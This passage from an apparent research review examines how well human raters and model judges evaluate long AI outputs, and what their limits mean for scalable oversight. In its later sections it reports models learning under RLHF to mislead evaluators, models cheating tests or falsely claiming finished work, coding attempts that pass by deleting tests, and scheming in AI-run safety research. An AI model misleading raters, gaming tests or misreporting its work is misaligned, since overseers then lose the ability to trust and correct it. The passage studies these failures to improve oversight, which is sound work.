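| Segments (average length) | Separate marking | Side-by-side marking | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, all | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Shortest third (13 words) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
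| Longest third (53 words) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| English to German, all | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shortest third (11 words) | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Longest third (129 words) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Seeing two translations together clearly helped with the shortest third of segments. With the longest third, most of the advantage disappeared, and for German a plain choice between the two produced less agreement than marking them separately. Song and colleagues suggest that a plain choice makes people weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, which increases cognitive load. Each third has only 34 to 74 segments, so the figures are imprecise. Still, if pairs start to lose their advantage at around 100 words, it would be unwise to assume they keep it at 3,000.

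Side-by-side marking had a larger effect on consistency. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same wrong words, translators marked the error in both 27% of the time when they worked on them separately and 67.5% of the time when they worked on them side by side. For German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

The display may not have caused all of that gain. Consistency also rose about half as much between translations that never appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues think comparing translations sharpened people's standards in general. But the translators did the separate marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so another year of practice could also have helped.

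### Fifty-one lawyers

The most relevant test for long outputs is *JudgmentBench*, which compares pairwise choices with rubrics on legal work. Its 30 tasks come from a private collection of realistic assignments for large law firms, such as drafting a reply brief or checking a contract for change-of-control clauses. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt set the level for six attributes at once, including completeness, precision and nuance.

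Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the outputs. For each task, a lawyer got one output from each level. The lawyer then either scored all three with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better output in each of the three pairs, without ties. Lawyers alternated formats from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
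|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of levels in the right order after pooling all lawyers | 91% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A tie between two rubric scores counts as half a match, so random scoring would get 50%. The difference of 12.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6.

Pooling lawyers' judgments improves choices between outputs much more than it improves rubric scores. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and the choices are independent, the majority is right 93% of the time, close to the observed 91%. Rubric scores hardly improve with more lawyers, which suggests that the rubrics don't capture the difference in quality. When lawyers scored an excellent and an intermediate output on the same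 criterion, the two outputs got the same points about three-quarters of the time. Some rubrics also had only two or three criteria.

The intended order is an imperfect standard. The researchers deliberately kept the differences subtle, and GPT-5.4, as a judge, preferred the excellent output to the good one only 69% of the time. A lawyer who preferred a "good" memo to an "excellent" one may sometimes have been right.

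The time saving applies only to sets of three, which need three judgments in either format. For eight outputs, scoring each one on the rubric would take about 38 minutes at the median, while comparing every pair would take 28 choices and 54 minutes. Choosing pairs by merge sort would take up to 33 minutes, and a knockout would take 13.

The lawyers can't have read everything either. An average reader gets through about 460 words in 1.92 minutes, and in half of the pairs, one output was at least about 595 words *longer* than the other. Each output appeared in two pairs, which saves some reading, but the lawyers must still have made many choices without reading both outputs in full.

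### Reversing the lengths

The lawyers chose quickly between long documents, so they may have been choosing by length. In the original pairs, the output meant to be better was also longer 99.3% of the time.

To test this, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for another 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent output and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the weaker output had been 400 words shorter than the excellent one, the new version was about 400 words longer. The share of choices for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

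A simple model splits the original result into a part that goes with length, D, and a remainder, Q:

before: 50 + Q + D = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − D = 43.7

Half the drop is 13.3 percentage points, so D = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points above chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

Some of this may not be bias, since a longer memo may cover an exception that the shorter one leaves out. Asking the model for a longer version may also have improved the weaker output, in which case some of the lawyers who switched were right to. The lawyers weren't choosing by length alone, because that would have given them a score of 99.3% in the original test. They also weren't more likely to choose the longer output when the difference in length was larger.

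The rubrics give ambiguous evidence about the value of the extra text. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five rubrics and found that most concerned the same six qualities as the prompt, especially completeness. If the longer outputs were much more complete, they should have scored noticeably higher, but they scored barely higher. Either the extra text added little of value, or it contained good points that the rubric writers hadn't thought of. Scoring the new, longer outputs with the same rubrics would help a little, but it would be better to have lawyers with plenty of time list what each longer version adds.

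### When preferences do no better

Other studies have compared choices with separate ratings, and they disagree about which works better.

The clearest advantage of choices over ratings comes from a study of art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings using both choices and ratings. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with choices and 0.697 with ratings. Each expert made 3,060 choices and only 250 ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments. The choices ordered the paintings but didn't measure how good they were, so the researchers used ratings that the experts agreed on to put the order on a five-point scale. An expert can take in two paintings at a glance, which avoids the main difficulty of comparing long texts.

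*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for pairs with answers of about 250 words. Paid online workers compared answers on seven qualities, such as coverage and coherence. After the researchers removed the workers who seemed least competent, agreement (alpha) was 0.41 for choices and 0.21 for ratings. Agreement on choices had been 0.19 before that step, so selecting workers mattered about as much as the format. The ratings also came from a small side study of 47 answers. The researchers describe pairs as more reliable but more expensive.

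Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no such advantage. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses, once by rating each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them. Two students made the same choice for 59% of pairs. When the researchers inferred preferences from the ratings instead, the students agreed on 54%, and the kappas were almost identical at 0.40 and 0.38.

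Students' direct choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev think this suggests that choices and ratings may measure different things. But ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often contradicted themselves even when the format stayed the same.

Ties may explain some of the conflict between these studies. Fifty paintings rated on a five-point scale must share five scores, so ratings lose a lot of detail that choices between paintings can recover. A rating scale loses less detail when there are only two responses to separate, but it still loses some. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where they had given both the same helpfulness score.

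That extra detail made little difference to the reward models Wang and colleagues trained. On a standard test, the best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0%, and the best trained only on choices scored 92.7%. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the choices scored 93.7%.

### Choosing a format by purpose

To find the best output, a rater doesn't need a full ranking. A knockout requires the least reading of the pairwise methods, but one careless verdict can eliminate the best output in the first round. For the same 14L of reading, the rater could score all eight outputs once and then compare the top three in pairs. The best output would then only need to score in the top three to get a closer look. These studies don't test that combination, but it uses ratings to separate outputs that differ a lot and pairwise choices to separate those that are close.

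Ordering all the outputs is harder, and the right format depends on length. Four short answers fit on a screen, and a rater can rank them quickly in one go. With eight long reports, it is better to divide the pairs among several raters and combine their choices with Bradley-Terry. If 14 people judge two pairs each, nobody reads more than four reports, and no single misreading affects the whole order. The total reading is still 56L, but raters may not need to judge every pair. In a proxy test by Zhao and colleagues, comparing half of the possible pairs among 50 paintings gave nearly the same order as comparing all of them. If the developer only needs to separate good reports from bad ones, ratings are enough.

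Choosing between two outputs is a poor way to find faults. If all four lease memos cite invented court decisions, one of them still wins. With a checklist, a rater can check whether each cited decision exists, which shows the developer what to fix. Comparison can also help if the rater marks the errors. Translators in a Chinese-to-English study by Song and colleagues marked a greater number of serious accuracy errors when they rated translations side by side than when they rated them separately, and a review of 50 segments confirmed that they had missed many of these errors the first time.

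Checklists depend on someone knowing what to ask. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses experts' choices between pairs of reports to train a model that writes a rubric for each request. The rubrics' scores matched the experts' preferences in 65.7% of new pairs, not far below the 71.4% agreement between two experts. But a rubric learned this way will probably leave out any fault that the experts overlooked.

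## What the limits mean for scalable oversight

If raters overlook a fault, it doesn't count against the system, either in training or in a safety evaluation. The case that rater limits threaten oversight builds on this in four steps:

1. Developers train and evaluate AI systems on what raters prefer.
2. As outputs get longer, raters read and check a smaller share of each one.
3. More of the faults in those outputs therefore go unpenalized.
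4. Training removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the others in place, or even encourages them.

Step 1 is only partly true, because for code and mathematics developers can also train on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Step 2 has good support for short texts, where people often decide before they finish reading. But GDPval's graders spent over an hour on a comparison, so a developer who pays for the time can slow the decline. Step 3 usually follows, but a rater who skips half a report may know which half matters.

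The fourth step makes the argument worrying, and it doesn't require the system to deceive anyone. For example, 1,000 reports might contain 100 obvious faults, such as a garbled table, and 100 hidden ones, such as an invented source deep in the text. Raters might catch 90% of the obvious faults and 20% of the hidden ones. The example assumes that training removes exactly the share that raters catch.

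| | Obvious faults | Hidden faults | Total | Share raters would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 200 | 55% |
| After training | 10 | 80 | 90 | 28% |

The system now has fewer than half as many faults as before. But the faults that raters can see fell from 110 to 25, so the system looks better than it is, and most of the remaining faults are ones that raters miss. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the cause optimization pressure.

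Hidden faults still became less common in this example. They would become more common only if they helped an output win, as an invented court decision might if it made a legal memo more persuasive.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval has this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, using questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. Both have answers that a computer can check. The researchers recruited evaluators from universities and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and gave them roughly three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

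Training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but not at answering correctly. After training, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs. Wen and colleagues calculated these figures using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

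The time limit matters because an average reader gets through about 700 words in three minutes, and QuALITY passages run to several thousand. Evaluators therefore had to rely on the model's own explanation, and would presumably have caught more with a whole afternoon. The experiment therefore supports step 4 under the conditions step 2 describes. It's a poor guide to the size of the effect today, because the models were far weaker than current ones.

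Newer models still produce misleading work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. In these figures, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. They don't show that human ratings caused the behavior, since training on automatic tests also rewards a system for appearing to succeed.

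### What more reading time doesn't fix

Raters can miss some faults even when they read every word. In the experiment on emissions figures, people caught only 31% of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. A reader without that knowledge could have studied the same figure for an hour and still missed the error.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran into this limit with experts. They wanted to measure how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, and they needed human judgments as a standard because the field has few right answers to check against. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Four researchers scored each set of three, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

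The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. The human-written proposals used as a starting point were about 700 words long, which takes three minutes to read. If the new ones were of similar length, the researchers had time to read each one carefully once and think about it a little, but not to look up earlier work.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a model to sort the causes of disagreement.

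| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far a proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They expected different results, such as whether a technique would generalize | 23% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
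| Other | 19% |

Slower reading would help with the first two causes, which make up 23% of the total. Missing knowledge directly accounts for another 9%, and probably for part of the disagreement about expected results, since a specialist may have seen a similar technique fail. Neither more time nor more expertise would settle the differences in weighting.

Discussion didn't produce agreement across the group either. Afterwards, judgments matched those of researchers outside the discussion 49% of the time. Agreement rose only for judgments reported with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and each figure covers fewer than 80 comparisons. To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept strongly confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers' scores matched the label 77% of the time.

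The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, while most others were close to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among those near chance, although both were leading models on general tests of AI agents. General progress in AI evidently doesn't guarantee progress on this test. With only 92 pairs, though, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

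Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it matched only about four of the 18 labels for pairs that answered the same prompt. A model judge standing in for a rater has to choose between answers to the same prompt. Models did poorly partly because they rewarded proposals for answering the prompt closely, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

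TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have worked, so a model that disagreed with a label may have been right. The 77% also overstates human performance, because the researchers selected pairs on which people were confident and far from neutral. A developer who relied on one expert's six-minute reading of an ordinary pair of proposals would be getting something close to a guess.

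### Splitting the work into parts

If a whole report is too much for one person, several people can each take a piece. The two 3,000-word reports, for example, have 22,500 possible pairs of sentences between them. If both have the same ten sections of 15 sentences, and a different rater compares each section, every rater has 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs and about two and a half minutes of reading.

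Splitting the task gives each rater less to attend to and remember, and lets them work in parallel, but the ten raters together still read all 6,000 words. Splitting suits jobs like checking the 80 court decisions cited in four legal memos, because each check has a clear answer that doesn't depend on the others.

People who each read only one section can miss some faults. If section two of a memo assumes 30 days' notice and section seven assumes 60, each section may look fine to its reader. An omission may also go unnoticed because it isn't in anyone's section. Someone still has to combine the ten verdicts into one and decide whether a bad section on costs outweighs a good one on law.

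Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a more general objection. They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next, more capable model is safe. The research produces an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. People can divide this work into experiments and check the code for each one, but that leaves two judgments that are hard to supervise, meaning that there is no clear standard for them and people often get them wrong in a consistent way.

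Researchers can't put a possibly dangerous model in charge of something important to see what happens, so they test its honesty in artificial situations or study weaker models. A reviewer can confirm that such an experiment ran correctly and still not know how well its result will hold for the real system.

The other is how to add up evidence whose errors go together. Suppose a developer runs five safety tests, and each would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five miss it with probability

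0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about once in 3,000 cases. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that all five rest on the same false assumption and miss together, and that otherwise each misses 11% of the time, independently. Each test still misses 20% of the time, so a reviewer who examines them one by one sees no difference. But all five now miss the dangerous model about once in ten cases.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more correlated errors than human research, because the agents share training data and often the same weights. Reviewers may also find those errors harder to recognize. Their example is an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which lets the model being tested know that it is a test. Human researchers make correlated mistakes too. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until later experiments corrected them. The paper's central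 claim is that safety research can't count on such a correction, because the mistake may not come to light until a dangerous model is released.

This is an argument about future research programs, and the paper doesn't measure how correlated the errors would be. A small test in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) gives some idea. It includes ten harmful responses that an automatic safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, models from two different companies, each caught only one of the ten, and both caught the same one, so using them together would have caught no more than using either alone.

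The ten responses were hard cases, selected because one judge had already missed them, and people might dispute whether some were harmful. A second opinion worked much better when the original judge had been unsure. In those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful responses, though it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Extra judges therefore seem most useful for cases that already look doubtful, and less useful for finding hidden faults.

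### Specialists who can only say no

Work that spans several fields may be beyond any single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the observation that a specialist can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is.

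Their method works on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a patient has one of four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. For each patient, one of the four specialists, chosen at random, says whether the diagnosis from their field is correct. If they say yes, the researchers have the correct answer, and if they say no, the researchers have a *complementary label*, their term for a label that rules out one answer.

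These labels are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right, even if nobody knows the correct diagnosis for any of the patients concerned. A system that gives the right answer never picks the option the specialist ruled out. A system that gives a wrong answer has picked one of three wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of those three at random, so the two coincide a third of the time. In general, if there are K options and the system avoids the ruled-out one in a share q of cases, its accuracy is

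A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

A system that avoids the ruled-out diagnosis 90% of the time is therefore right in 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of cases.

A complementary label, which only rules out one answer, contains less information than an ordinary label, which gives the correct answer. A developer therefore needs more complementary labels for an equally precise estimate. With K options and accuracy A, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2) / A times as many. At 70% accuracy, matching the precision of 100 ordinary labels takes about 386 complementary labels with four options and 1,243 with ten.

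The estimate is also sensitive to mistakes. If specialists rule out the right answer often enough to lower q by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy falls by three points when there are four options and by nine points when there are ten. Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical and financial questions as a proof of concept. They also used the estimates to guide the automatic design of AI agents, which then performed better.

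The formula doesn't apply to research reports, because they don't come with a list of options of which exactly one is right, but the division of labor still could. A property lawyer might reject a report on buying an office building because it misstates the lease, and an accountant might reject it because it gets the tax wrong. Neither has to judge the whole report. But if both accept it, it may still have faults that neither knows how to spot.

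### Critics, debate and consultation

Another remedy is to keep one person in charge and give them help from AI, such as a critic model or a debate between two models. In a *consultation*, the person questions a single model about its answer.

Whether such help appears to work depends on what researchers compare it with. In many consultation experiments, they assign the model a side to argue, which is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the model scores 50%. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it would give anyway. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%. A debate that gets judges to 70% would look successful compared with the first format but not the second.

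In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used the harder comparison in two studies. They told participants that the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people answered questions that were difficult without special knowledge. The model was 75% accurate on these questions. Everyone could talk to it freely, and half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. In the second study, people checked the model's long answers online, and half the participants also got the model's guidance on how to check them.

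Neither kind of help had an overall advantage, but reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the second study, online research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

As models improve, an aid that helps only when the model is wrong becomes harder to justify by average accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading both arguments raises accuracy by 12 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 4 when the model is right, because people abandon correct answers. If the model is right 75% of the time, the gain of 0.25 × 12 = 3 points cancels the loss of 0.75 × 4 = 3. If it is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls by 3.2 points overall. An overseer might still accept that loss, because simply believing the model gives high average accuracy but no protection when the model is wrong, and finding those errors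 may be the overseer's only job.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one round of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that people may have done well mostly by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything they know. Another possible explanation for the lower accuracy in longer conversations is that people talked longer about harder questions.

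Recchia and colleagues cite a wider review of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, which found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, particularly on decisions and when the AI was better than the person. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, though.

The two studies suggest that an explanation from the system under review is weak protection against its errors, and readers who are short of time will probably be the most tempted to rely on one. The participants were not experts, however, and the results don't rule out debate, which neither study tested, or critics that point to a specific line someone can check.

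### Shortlists from a model judge

A programmer with 40 attempts at one fix can't read them all, but a model judge could cut the 40 to four, and there is a reasonable case for letting it. The judge in CompareDR matched most of one person's preferences between research reports. It did less well when Wu and colleagues deliberately revised reports and asked whether the quality had changed. On a combined measure where 100% is perfect, it scored 64.2%, compared with 37.8% for a method that scored each report separately. This second test comes closer to measuring accuracy than the first, because people had confirmed the effects of the 119 revisions it used.

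Model judges also have trouble with large sets. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave language models questions with one correct answer among 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 options. The tasks included general knowledge questions and medical diagnosis. In every model family they tested, accuracy fell as the number of options grew, including when the models reasoned step by step.

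Longer prompts explain little of this. When the researchers added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text and kept the options the same, one small model's accuracy didn't fall on the knowledge questions, though it fell by up to 8.5 points on the medical ones. The difficulty seems to come from comparing the options. As options were added, the models gave the correct answer lower scores, while the best wrong answer's score stayed fairly steady. The models also increasingly chose options from early in the list, and a correct answer near the end rarely displaced a wrong one that was already ahead.

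Two remedies each recovered about 20 percentage points with 160 options. In one, the model chooses within small groups and then among the winners, much like a knockout between human raters. In the other, the model chooses several times with the options in different orders, and the results are combined. Most of the models were small and the options were short, so the decline may be larger or smaller for a current model reading 40 code changes. But Lin and colleagues also saw a decline in a stronger commercial model, and grouping takes little enough extra work to use anyway.

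Someone reading even a good shortlist can't see what the judge dropped, which may include the best output. If the judge keeps the best attempt 80% of the time, and the programmer picks it from the four on the shortlist 80% of those times, the programmer ends up choosing it only 64% of the time. Reading the shortlist more carefully can't raise that above 80%.

A shortlist also hides how the system usually behaves. Suppose 30 of the 40 attempts made the test pass by deleting it, and the judge shortlisted none of those. The programmer sees four real fixes and concludes that the system is careful. The missing information hardly matters for choosing a fix, but it is crucial for deciding how far to trust the system. The shortlist hides disagreement between outputs too, which people in the ten-answer study had used as a warning.

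Finally, shortlisting raises the share of attempts with faults that the judge misses. Suppose 12 of the 40 attempts have a fault that the judge recognizes and four others have one that it doesn't. Removing the 12 raises the share with hidden faults from 10% to 14%. The share would be higher still if the hidden fault made a change look better, for instance by making it shorter.

A simple precaution is to add one randomly chosen reject, unmarked, to each shortlist of four. People then have a quarter more to read, but over many tasks their choices show how often they prefer an output the judge rejected.

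Developers also need human judgments to decide which model judge to use. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a study in which people ranked six AI research attempts per task, on tasks where a rubric-based model judge and a baseline model judge disagreed. People agreed with the rubric-based judge on 63% of the disputed pairs, but the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.109). The pairs most useful for choosing between two judges may also be among the hardest for people to compare.

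### When nobody has to read everything

Rater limits matter less if developers don't need each verdict to be right. Noisy choices, averaged over enough requests, can rank systems sensibly even though raters often disagree about single reports. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) had 17 people compare reports from three AI research agents on 176 requests. Agreement between people was fairly low, but their combined votes ranked the agents in the same order as a model judge's scores for clarity and insight.

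Three agents can be ranked in only six ways, so a match could easily be luck. The clarity scores were also almost identical, at 89.4, 89.5 and 89.8. The general point still holds as long as raters' errors are mostly random.

Averages are much less useful for detecting rare, disastrous errors. Suppose raters prefer a new system's reports to an old one's 60% of the time, but one in a hundred of the new system's reports contains a disastrous error. Even if every rater spots the error and rejects that report, the new system's win rate falls only from 60% to 59.4%. Telling those two figures apart would take about 27,000 comparisons. A developer would do better to search for such errors directly than to rely on raters' votes.

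Automatic checks are a stronger reply, because they can remove the need to read. A proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its language. A mathematician still has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it to be sure that the right thing was proved, but can skip the proof itself, however long it is. For that kind of work, the second step of the argument, that longer outputs lead to worse checking, mostly fails.

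Tests do something similar for code, but less completely. A program can pass every test and still have a fault that none covers, and a system that has learned to cheat tests will produce such programs more often.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that much of AI safety research could go the same way. If a task ends in a number that anyone can verify, such as how well a model resists attempts to make it break its rules, people can give the task even to an AI system they don't trust. Someone still has to decide which numbers are worth improving. The post also concedes that some questions are hard to turn into a number at all, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. That is one of the judgments Bowkis and colleagues say people can't supervise well.

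According to Baig and colleagues, other studies have scored judgment about research against results, using citation counts, publication and the outcomes of experiments. A model could be good at predicting how experiments will turn out and still disagree with experts about which proposals matter, so the low TASTE scores don't prove that models have poor judgment about research in general.

Many long outputs mix claims that software can check with claims it can't. A program with access to a database of court decisions could look up all 80 citations in the four lease memos within minutes, and it would find the invented decision on page nine as easily as one on page one. It couldn't reliably tell whether a real decision supports the argument built on it. The lawyer would still have to read for that, but would have more time to do so because the program had looked up the citations.
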